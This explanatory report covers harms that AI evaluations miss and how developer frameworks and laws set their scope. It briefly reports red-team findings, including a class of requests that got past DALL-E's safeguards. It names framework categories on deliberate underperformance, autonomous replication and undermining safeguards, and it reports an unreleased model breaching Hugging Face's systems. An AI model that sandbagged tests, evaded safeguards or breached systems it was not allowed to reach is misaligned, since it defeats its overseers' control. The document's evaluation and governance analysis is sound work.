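# Harms that standard AI model evaluations leave out, and how to measure them

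## What standard evaluations measure and why some harms escape them

A model evaluation is a systematic test of an AI model's abilities or behaviour, which the developer usually runs before release. The two standard forms are benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model behave harmfully. Developers describe their testing in a system card, a document they publish alongside the model.

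Both forms examine what a model puts out in response to an input. Four harms mostly occur outside those outputs. People can lose their jobs to AI. Data workers, whom companies pay to label, write, rate or filter the material that trains and moderates AI systems, can work in poor conditions. People who lean on AI can suffer skill loss, meaning they become less able to do things without it or never learn to do them. Weeks or months of use can change a person's mood, relationships, beliefs or independence. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) notes that a model can do well on capability benchmarks and still impose hidden ecological and labour burdens.

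### Externalities, and costs that users impose on themselves

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make, sell or buy a product, and that the product's price does not reflect. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, uses the traditional example of pollution. A factory owner weighs the direct cost of production against the profit but leaves out the cost to a home owner near the smokestack. The total cost to society is higher than the factory's own cost, and the factory produces more than it would if it had to pay the difference. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou suggested that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they cause, which requires someone to measure that harm.

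The term "externality" fits some of the four harms better than others. The price of a model includes data workers' wages, which compensate them for part of the harm the work does to them. The externality is the harm the wages don't cover, such as distress that outlasts the contract. Job loss reaches people through the market, so economists call it a pecuniary externality. They treat it differently from pollution such as smoke because it need not make the economy as a whole less efficient, even though the displaced worker is worse off.

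Users are parties to the transaction, so harm to them is not strictly an externality. *Regulating Internalities* (Allcott and Sunstein, 2015) uses the term "internalities" for costs that people impose on themselves by acting against their own best interest. In its model, a person buys a product when the value they place on it at the moment of choice, d, exceeds its price, p. The product's true value to them is v, and d = v − b, where b is their bias. If b is negative, the person overvalues the product and may buy it even though v is below p.

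Allcott and Sunstein count a choice as a true preference when the person makes it actively, with good information and after considering what matters. By that standard, a programmer who knowingly lets an old skill go has suffered no internality, and an evaluator who reports one needs some evidence that the user would have chosen otherwise. Harm to users belongs with the other harms because it is neither reflected in the product's price nor measured by the test before release.

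### What happens in a benchmark run

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems with short answers, and the metric is exact match. A program compares the model's answer to each problem with the stored answer, and the score is the share that match. Leaderboards rank models by such scores. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), engineers, regulators and journalists all rely on these rankings, and writing and annotating the test cases takes a lot of human labour.

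Standard evaluations favour questions with checkable answers. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% applied uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reality Check* that most benchmarks for generative AI are also "single-turn", meaning that each query gets one response before the test starts afresh. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) notes that a test that scores isolated responses cannot detect a model that repeatedly encourages dependence in users.

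Bean and colleagues are mainly concerned with construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon being tested. Better construct validity would make benchmarks more trustworthy without widening what they cover. For example, a perfect test of arithmetic would still give no evidence about pupils who stop practising arithmetic because a model does it for them. Even the work of making benchmarks trustworthy is unfinished. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for AI evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

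### What happens in a red-teaming exercise

Red-teaming began in military war-gaming, where a team would think like the enemy to expose weak points in a plan, and then spread to cybersecurity (*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 2026). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the scope, structure or criteria of red-teaming for AI.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has outside experts test its models. Staff first decide which risks to prioritise and choose suitable testers, such as scientists or people who know a region's politics. They also decide which version of the model the testers will see, since testing an early version without safeguards reveals different things from testing the finished product. The testers receive instructions and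 an interface, try to provoke failures, and write up what they find, often with the prompt, the model's reply, a category and a risk level. OpenAI then turns some findings into automated tests.

The method can find problems that nobody had thought to benchmark. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice. Testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found a class of requests that got past its defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

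Ahmad and colleagues suggest that each area of testing start from the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" That wording allows for bystanders, who are left out mostly because of how findings are written up. A prompt and a reply can document an imitated voice, but not a trainee whom a firm decided not to hire. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* makes a related criticism, that the adversarial framing often sidelines structural harms such as the marginalisation of dialects.

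### What a system card reports

In September 2026, the developer Anthropic published a card of more than 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers seven areas: severe risks under the company's safety framework (its written policy on them), cyber abilities, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment, the model's welfare, and capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

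The contents list has no heading for employment or for users' skills. In two sentences on data workers, Anthropic states that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces and that its procurement contracts set out wellness standards. The passage gives no figures for pay, hours or the number of workers. Model welfare takes up more than 25 pages.

Current system cards do cover effects on users, but only by evaluating the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among six categories of test for users under 18. The score measures how well the model follows OpenAI's standards in difficult conversations drawn from real use. This is useful because a model that presents itself as a substitute for friends could plausibly cause harm, but the score includes no data on teenagers after the conversation ends.

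### How researchers have mapped what lies beyond the model

Two frameworks from 2023 set out the problem in terms that later work has kept. The earlier one came out of workshops with some thirty experts. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, separate what an evaluator can examine in a base system from what an evaluator can examine only among people and in society. A base system is a model with its components, including its training data, before anyone has settled on a use for it. The base list has seven categories:

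- bias and stereotypes
- cultural values and sensitive content
- unequal performance
- privacy
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- data and content moderation labour

Overreliance on outputs and effects on the labour market belong to the society category, where results depend heavily on how companies deploy the system. Solaiman and colleagues note that fewer general evaluations exist for these longer-term effects. Oxford University Press published the guide as a handbook chapter, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems* (2025), two and a half years after the first version.

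*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a Google DeepMind paper (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), describes three layers of evaluation, each of which adds context. The idea comes from safety engineering. Industries that handled hazardous materials used to check each component for faults and take the combined results as proof that the whole system was safe. This approach fails where people and software interact freely.

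Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their running example. At the capability layer, an evaluator measures how often a model states falsehoods. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator measures whether people believe them, which depends on who is reading and on whether the product labels synthetic content. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, such as whether widespread falsehoods reduce trust in shared media or whether fact-checkers and other institutions contain them. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. Most of the evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues collected were at the capability layer.

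Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, argue that model developers are best placed to test capabilities, companies that build applications and public authorities to study use, and wider public bodies to assess economic and social effects, though no layer is one group's responsibility alone. A developer can fairly say that it cannot run a labour-market study before launch, but its capability results are still useful to whoever does run one because they can give early warning of harm.

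The frameworks disagree about where to classify data labour. Solaiman and colleagues list it under the base system because the labour goes into making the model. Weidinger and colleagues place harm to annotators in the human interaction layer because annotators are exposed to a model's output. They differ less on methods. Solaiman and colleagues recommend checking working conditions against published standards such as the Fairwork Principles and documenting pay and instructions, while Weidinger and colleagues mention surveys and interviews. Neither approach involves prompting the finished model, so a team will not learn about data labour if it classes it under "base system" and assigns it to its benchmark engineers.

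Schwartz and colleagues later divided the effects of AI systems into three orders. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, second-order effects are the longer-term results of using it, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. In their scheme, benchmarks measure only first-order effects. Finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of work requires program evaluation, which studies how something performs in practice.

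### Four reasons a harm escapes

An evaluator can use these schemes to decide where to look. Four features of a harm determine whether a pre-release test will miss it, and a harm can have several of them at once.

A harm may affect someone outside the conversation. A test transcript includes only the person or program that writes the prompt and the model that replies, so it leaves out, for example, a translator whose client has switched to a chatbot.

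Some harms appear only in aggregate. Weidinger and colleagues point out that an effect too small to detect in individual interactions can still matter across a whole system. Suppose an assistant makes one user in a thousand markedly more isolated. A trial with 500 people has about a 61% chance of including no such user, while a product with 100 million users would have 100,000 of them. Job loss is aggregate in a different way, because an employer cuts a job in response to many completed tasks rather than any single one.

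Harms that develop slowly are also hard to measure. A benchmark item ends when the model replies, but habits and relationships change over months. Weidinger and colleagues cite the hypothesis that isolation from overuse of technology may appear only after frequent exposure, in the hours between sessions. Testing this requires a longitudinal study, which follows the same people over time, and the developer may well have replaced the model by the end of a year-long study.

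Finally, the harm may be to workers, and may happen before the model is finished. Workers gather, clean and label data before training starts, and they rate interim versions during development. Some of this work continues after release, when people moderate or correct outputs. The model's answers don't show how employers treated these workers, so the evidence has to come from contracts, pay records and the workers' own accounts.

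| Harm | Outside the conversation | Only in aggregate | Late | Before the model exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Yes, for workers who are not users | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data workers' conditions | Yes | No | Sometimes, as with lasting distress | Mostly |
| Skill loss | No | Partly: a profession's decline shows only across many people | Yes | No |
| Long-term user effects | Mostly no; family and friends may also feel them | Often, where individual effects are small | Yes | No |

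### One product, four harms

A hypothetical coding assistant passes every test before release. It fixes bugs at a record rate, refuses to write malware, ignores malicious instructions hidden in web pages and answers distressed users with care.

Long before the launch, a contractor's staff spent months rating the assistant's draft code and filtering violent text out of its training data. The contractor paid them per item and offered no counselling. If it had doubled the pay and hired a psychologist, and the staff had chosen the same labels, the model and its evaluation scores would have been unchanged.

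A software firm buys an AI assistant for its forty senior programmers. It dismisses nobody, but the following spring it cancels plans to hire five trainees. The trainees never used the assistant, and no single answer it gave kept them from being hired. The firm may also have cancelled the hiring because it had few orders, so attributing the lost jobs to the assistant requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it.

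One junior programmer joined just before the cut. She pastes each error message into the assistant and accepts the fix, which is nearly always right. An evaluator would give every one of these exchanges full marks. A year later, the firm's service fails on a night when the assistant is also down, and she cannot find the fault.

Her colleague works from home and starts asking the assistant the questions he used to ask his teammates. By autumn he talks to it most evenings, first about work and then about everything else, and he has stopped going to the weekly lunch. The assistant is kind in every reply, and in several it suggests that he call a friend. Someone who read the whole log still could not tell whether the assistant drew him away from the lunches or he turned to it because he was already lonely.

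## Reading how a framework sets its boundaries

The list of severe risks is the easiest part of a developer's safety framework to find, but the rule for choosing those risks is more useful. That rule, often in a definition or a footnote, lets a reader work out whether the framework would cover an unlisted harm, and why.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability when the risk it creates meets all of these criteria:

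- **Plausible:** someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario ends in severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI (the most capable models).
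- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or no feasible measure can put it right.

In a footnote, OpenAI sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It says its other safety work deals with many lesser harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

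The criteria apply to capabilities, which are things a model can do. They therefore exclude harms that come from how a company builds or sells a model, before anyone assesses how bad those harms are.

Each capability on the framework's tracked list has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which also requires them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI can still test for harms that are not on the list, as it does for emotional reliance among teenagers, but the results don't trigger safeguards under the framework.

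Five "Research Categories" fall between the two positions. They cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI commits to developing tests for these.

### Why persuasion left the list

The first version of the framework also tracked persuasion. Its Critical threshold, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. In Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the company would stop testing models for this risk before release.

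OpenAI left persuasion out of its framework because many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and because the risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also supports technical standards and state laws on labelling where content came from.

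OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails, which makes it harder to predict how the company would treat other social harms. It would be hard to argue that the risk is implausible. The risk could also count as "net new", even though propaganda is old, because that criterion covers scale and cost, and AI could change both. Persuasion more likely fails on measurement. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that the risk is difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

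Difficulty of measurement cannot fully explain why OpenAI left persuasion out of its Research Categories. OpenAI also says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, yet it kept nuclear capabilities as a Research Category. This suggests that OpenAI gave more weight to severity, or to the view that society should handle the problem. A manipulated election need not kill anyone, and its harm has no agreed dollar value, so it fits poorly into a definition limited to casualties and economic damage.

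### The four harms under the five criteria

OpenAI has published no assessment of job loss, data workers' conditions, skill loss or long-term user effects against its criteria. The table is an independent reading of their wording, and OpenAI might dispute some of the entries.

| Criterion | Job loss | Data workers' conditions | Skill loss | Long-term user effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | No: the cause is an employer's conduct, not a capability | Yes, most clearly in safety-critical work | Yes |
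| Measurable by capability tests | No: scores do not settle what employers do | No | No: scores do not show how much people practise | Weakly: tests of replies cover only part of the cause |
| Severe | Possibly, on cost alone | Unlikely at OpenAI's bar | Only through a chain of events, such as errors during an outage | Possibly, with a very large user base |
| Net new | Arguable: automation is old, but its range and cost have changed | No: similar work existed before 2021 | Arguable: earlier tools also replaced practice | Arguable |
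| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly no | Partly: distress can be immediate, but employers can change conditions | Mostly no, if people can retrain | Mostly no, except for deaths and lasting injury |

Job loss comes closest to passing. If four million displaced workers each lost $50,000 a year, they would lose $200 billion a year in total, enough to meet the severity bar if lost wages count as economic damage. Employers and customers may gain part of what the workers lose, and OpenAI does not specify whether it would subtract those gains.

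Job loss has more difficulty meeting the measurability test. A model's score on accounting tasks shows that it could do some of an accountant's work. Whether firms then employ fewer accountants depends on prices, regulation, demand for accounts and managers' decisions, so the profession could shrink or grow with the same score. The speed of job loss also counts against including it. Layoffs can be sudden, but employment across an economy usually falls more slowly, and governments can respond with income support and retraining. Someone who doubts that those remedies would work at scale could reasonably change that entry to "yes", since the criterion depends on what counts as feasible.

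Whether long-term user effects count as irreversible depends on how the evaluator describes the outcome. A gradual loss of friendships can often be reversed, but a suicide at the end of that decline cannot. The total harm could also be large, since grave injury to one in 100,000 of 500 million users would affect 5,000 people. The main obstacle is again the measurability criterion, because OpenAI would need a capability test that closely tracked those injuries.

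The result does not measure how serious the harm to data workers is. A framework about capabilities would not cover their working conditions, however much testing improved.

### What has changed since April 2025

OpenAI still applied these thresholds to Astra in September 2026, although it had announced in August that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the revision to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The revision followed an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers sandboxes, monitoring and protection against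 misuse. Neither announcement indicates that the framework will cover a wider range of social harms.

The more relevant change for scope came in May 2026, when OpenAI published a second framework to meet legal requirements in the EU and California. That framework puts manipulation back on the list because of the EU's rules.

### How the EU Code sorts risks

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In July 2025, the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice explaining how to do this. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and signatories to the Code are presumed to comply with the Act. The Code, however, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

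Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out two routes by which a risk enters an assessment. The first is a fixed list. Every provider must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The second route is open-ended. A provider lists the risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Appendix 1 gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including public mental health, the environment, economic security, privacy, non-discrimination, democratic processes and concentration of power. The provider then analyses the listed risks and decides which are systemic.

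A provider therefore has to consider public mental health, but it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. An auditor can ask for the record of that decision. A useful record would name the harm, the evidence the provider looked at and the part of the definition that the harm did not meet.

#### The filter of "high-impact capabilities"

Appendix 1 separates the essential characteristics of a systemic risk from contributing ones. The three essential characteristics come from the AI Act. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the value chain (the companies that build on or use the model).

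Which harms the framework covers depends largely on the word "specific." Suppose a companion app runs on a small, three-year-old model and its users become isolated. A provider of a frontier model could argue that dependence on chatbots is not specific to advanced capabilities, since a weak model can cause it too. A critic could answer that a more capable model holds longer and more personal conversations, so some of the risk appears only at the frontier. Settling the disagreement would require comparing user outcomes across models of different strength.

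Job loss fits better here than under OpenAI's criteria. It plausibly grows as models learn to do more kinds of work, it could affect the EU market directly, and "economic security" is one of the examples. Skill loss is not among the examples, although a provider could consider it as a risk to critical sectors or to society as a whole. Data workers' conditions again fit badly. They may raise questions of fundamental rights, but they arise from employment during a model's production, not from the finished model's capabilities.

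The filter is awkward to apply to environmental harm. The largest models may need the most electricity to train, but the damage comes from the computing, not the capability it produces. A provider could use that distinction to leave out environmental harm, even though it is one of the examples.

#### The weaker test of "high velocity"

Speed matters less in the Code than in OpenAI's framework. The Code lists "high velocity", the possibility that a risk will materialise faster than people can respond, as one of six contributing characteristics. The other five are that the risk grows with the model's capability, that it grows with the model's reach, that it can set off further risks, that it is hard to reverse, and that a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

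The Code does not require a risk to have any particular contributing characteristic, so a provider that drops skill loss only because it develops over years has misapplied it. A risk with few of these characteristics is easier to dismiss, which still puts slow harms at a disadvantage, but they may have other characteristics. A change in how millions of people learn to write, for example, might be slow but also very dependent on reach and hard to reverse.

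Samwald and colleagues also tell signatories to interpret doubtful cases in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm, and to apply the precautionary principle where scientific data are lacking. Both instructions weaken the argument that a provider may ignore a harm because nobody has measured it yet.

Outsiders may have trouble checking why a provider left a risk out of its framework. CSET notes that providers need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only under limited conditions. A provider could consider economic security, reject it for a poor reason and never publish that reason.

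### How OpenAI applies the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary for the EU and its compliance document for California. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so both documents apply, with different boundaries.

The new document covers the Code's four mandatory risks and no others. It does not show which other risks OpenAI considered, so a reader cannot tell whether the company examined public mental health and rejected it.

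OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is thin. For each of the other three risks, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It sets no such tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than model evaluations beforehand.

That position is defensible, because an influence operation depends on who runs it and whom it reaches. But it is hard to reconcile with the Code, which includes model evaluations in the analysis of every identified risk. The case also shows why a heading in a framework is weak evidence that the framework covers a harm. Manipulation is formally in scope, but the framework states no level of capability that would require stronger safeguards.

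OpenAI's description of the risk is also narrower in emphasis than the Code's. Samwald and colleagues mention the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, influence over many turns of conversation, and exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. OpenAI concentrates on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A chatbot that gradually made one lonely user more dependent would be hard to fit under OpenAI's description, and also under the Code's, which refers to the targeting of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

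### What counts as a catastrophe in state law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. This is much lower than the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's summary of the SB 53 threshold mentions deaths but not serious injuries.

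The statute requires the harm to arise from a single incident, and this requirement excludes more harms than the numerical thresholds do. Suppose 10,000 firms each cancel plans to hire five trainees because of an AI assistant. There would be 50,000 fewer jobs, but no single incident would have caused the loss, and lost wages are also not damage to property. Sixty suicides after sixty separate relationships with a chatbot would exceed the statute's threshold for deaths, but they would probably count as sixty incidents.

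The statute also covers a harm only if it results from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Even a sudden economic shock would fall outside the definition unless it happened in one of those ways.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different test. That version defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. It still excluded job loss and dependence, because the harm had to involve a weapon or autonomous criminal conduct by a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.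 Many summaries describe the earlier bill, so anyone applying the New York test should use the amended text.

### Other developers draw the line elsewhere

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, finds that developers' policies share features such as conditions for halting development and plans to test models' full capabilities. It also stresses that each policy takes its own approach to risk.

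Developers often revise their safety frameworks, so an auditor needs the version that was in force when the model came out. Google DeepMind, for example, added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. DeepMind's September version also covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and models that might resist human control. Anthropic's 2025 policy set formal thresholds for help with weapons and for automated AI research, but only kept cyber operations under review. Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic had a threshold for job loss, skill loss or data workers' conditions.

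Two developers with similar products and access to similar research made opposite decisions about manipulation in the same year, which weakens any claim that the subject matter determines a framework's boundaries.

### The case for a short list

Thorough testing takes time and specialists. Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, and they expect teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. Safeguards add to the expense. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covered. A developer that tested and guarded against every social harm this thoroughly would have fewer resources for addressing biological weapons risks, or would do all of the work badly.

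A short list also allows clear thresholds. CSET argues that setting criteria in advance stops providers from adjusting their tolerance for risk when a release is near. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes something testers can observe. Testers watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combine them into a working attack. An equivalent threshold for skill loss would have to specify whose skill, how large a decline, over what period and compared with what. People could write one, but they would have far more room to argue about whether a model had crossed it.

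Defenders can add that other institutions are better suited to social problems, since a developer cannot run unemployment insurance or set a school curriculum. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue, or leaving it to its existing usage rules. OpenAI (2026) made the same division in the policy agenda it published in June, which places "Workforce and economic transition" under a heading about resilience rather than the one on safety.

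This last argument leaves out access to data. Labour ministries and universities can study effects on society, but developers hold the records of what people use their models for. Handing a problem to other institutions works only if they get that data. Thezvi makes a related point about persuasion, that society's need to act does not excuse OpenAI from acting as well.

### The case against it

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), objected to the timing of OpenAI's change. She told Goldman and Kahn that it would be a "troubling trend" if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems came closer to posing them. Her objection holds even if the new boundary is sensible, because a commitment gives little protection if a company can withdraw it once it becomes a constraint. The objection applies more directly to persuasion,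 which OpenAI once tracked, than to job loss, which it never tracked.

Courtney Radsch, a fellow at CDT and two other institutes, criticised the decision for ignoring context. She argued that persuasion may be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. A threshold based on total casualties can miss harm concentrated in a small group. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

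In Europe, the dispute was about what the law should require. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were concerned that a draft of the Code had made mandatory testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final text partly addresses that concern. Providers must always assess harmful manipulation, which Samwald and colleagues say could undermine democratic processes. False content and wider risks to democracy remain examples that a provider must consider but can reject.

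The measurability criterion also gives developers less reason to fund better tests, because harms without good tests stay off the list. OpenAI's Research Categories are meant to address this problem for capabilities such as autonomous replication. Thezvi reports that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, recommended restoring persuasion as at least a Research Category when asked to assess the company's argument. A model's recommendation is weak evidence, but the proposal is reasonable because it would commit OpenAI to developing a test without letting an unreliable one block a release.

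A framework also limits which models it covers, so even a harm on its list can go unevaluated in a model outside that limit. OpenAI's rules cover every frontier model it plans to release, along with some agents and major updates, and a group of company leaders decides unclear cases. Bogen criticised companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing safety evaluations of powerful new models. That same week, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

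## Auditing what published evaluations cover

A release with no safety report, like GPT-4.1's, is easy to judge. More often, a developer publishes a long document that covers some harms in detail, gives others one sentence and omits the rest. To compare such documents, an auditor needs a fixed list of harms and a rule for scoring what the developer wrote about each.

Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh, Jenny Chim and colleagues built a method of this kind for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a 2026 paper in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICML. The method relies on public documents, so a reader can repeat it on a new system card.

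### How the audit works

Between July and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues collected what developers published when they launched their models, including system cards, technical reports, blog posts and press releases. They merged the material for each release into one report, so the three sizes of Llama 3 that Meta launched together count once. This gave them 186 first-party reports. They also found 248 sources published after release, mostly peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. Third parties wrote 211 of these and developers wrote 17. In the other 20, a developer tested rivals' models alongside its own.

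They scored the documents on the seven base-system categories of Solaiman and colleagues, which run from bias to data and moderation labour. The scale measures detail:

- **0:** no mention, or a generic reference without details of an evaluation
- **1:** a vague statement that the developer checks for a problem, or that the model may have it
- **2:** a concrete method or result, with too little explanation of how the developer got it
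- **3:** enough about the data, metric, design and limitations for a reader to understand or repeat the evaluation

The rule for environmental and financial costs is looser. A developer gets a 1 for reporting technical details that would let someone estimate the cost, such as chip type and running time. The prices it charges customers do not count.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the scoring. Two of them independently scored each item in a subset of 390. They gave the same score on 85.4% of the items and came within one point on 96.2%. Many items were plain zeros, which are easy to agree on, so Krippendorff's alpha is more informative because it corrects for chance agreement. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.75 for release reports and 0.83 for later sources. That is good enough for averages over dozens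 of reports, but whether one developer gets a 1 or a 2 could still depend on the scorer.

### Scoring three invented sentences

Suppose three developers each write one sentence about the people who rated their model's answers.

The first statement, "We check that our suppliers treat data workers fairly," scores 1 because it mentions a check but doesn't describe what the check involved or its results.

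The second contains the sentence "Data workers on this project earned a median of $9 an hour." This scores 2 because it gives a result. The reader cannot tell whether the figure covers every worker or whether the hours include unpaid training.

The third reads: "An outside auditor divided the pay of all 1,200 raters by their logged hours, including training, for March to June and found a median of $9 an hour, with 18% of raters below the local living wage; the records exclude subcontractors in two countries." This scores 3 because it includes the method, the people, the period, a standard of comparison and a limitation.

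The second and third developers paid the same wage. A fourth that paid $25 an hour but published only the first sentence would score lower than both, because the scale does not measure how well a company behaves. Under the scoring rules, a developer that wrote "We did not examine working conditions" would get a 0, the same as one that did not mention the subject. Reuel and colleagues came across no such admission while building their dataset.

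### What developers and outsiders reported

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap is real, but those two numbers exaggerate it.

A developer that published nothing on privacy got a 0 for it, while an outside researcher who studied only bias got no privacy score. The 0.77 also includes results that developers published after release. The quarterly averages for release reports alone come to about 0.56, or about 1.7 without the zeros. The zeros for unreported topics therefore account for a little over half of the gap between release reports and outside work. Some of the rest may be due to peer review, since Reuel and colleagues accepted third-party work only if it was peer-reviewed, and reviewers expect authors to explain their methods.

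| Category | Release reports scoring above 0 | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50.0% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 46.2% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 41.4% | 154 |
| Unequal performance | 34.9% | 386 |
| Bias | 32.8% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17.2% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8.06% | 0 |

Reuel and colleagues also fitted a regression that controls for the year, the type of organisation and the developer's country. First-party sources had lower odds of a high score than third-party sources in six categories. Their odds were about a ninth as high for financial costs and about a hundredth as high for unequal performance. For labour, the main model's estimate is close to zero and very uncertain, because there were no third-party results to compare.

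The 8.06% for labour is 15 reports out of 186. None of the 33 reports from the second and third quarters of 2025 scored above 0. Reuel and colleagues found no third-party results on labour, but they searched for evaluations of foundation models, so they would have missed research on a labelling company that does not name the model its staff worked on. Someone deciding whether to buy a particular model would also have trouble using that research.

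Reporting also changed over time. The yearly averages below combine the quarterly figures in the audit, weighted by the number of reports.

| Year of release | Reports | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

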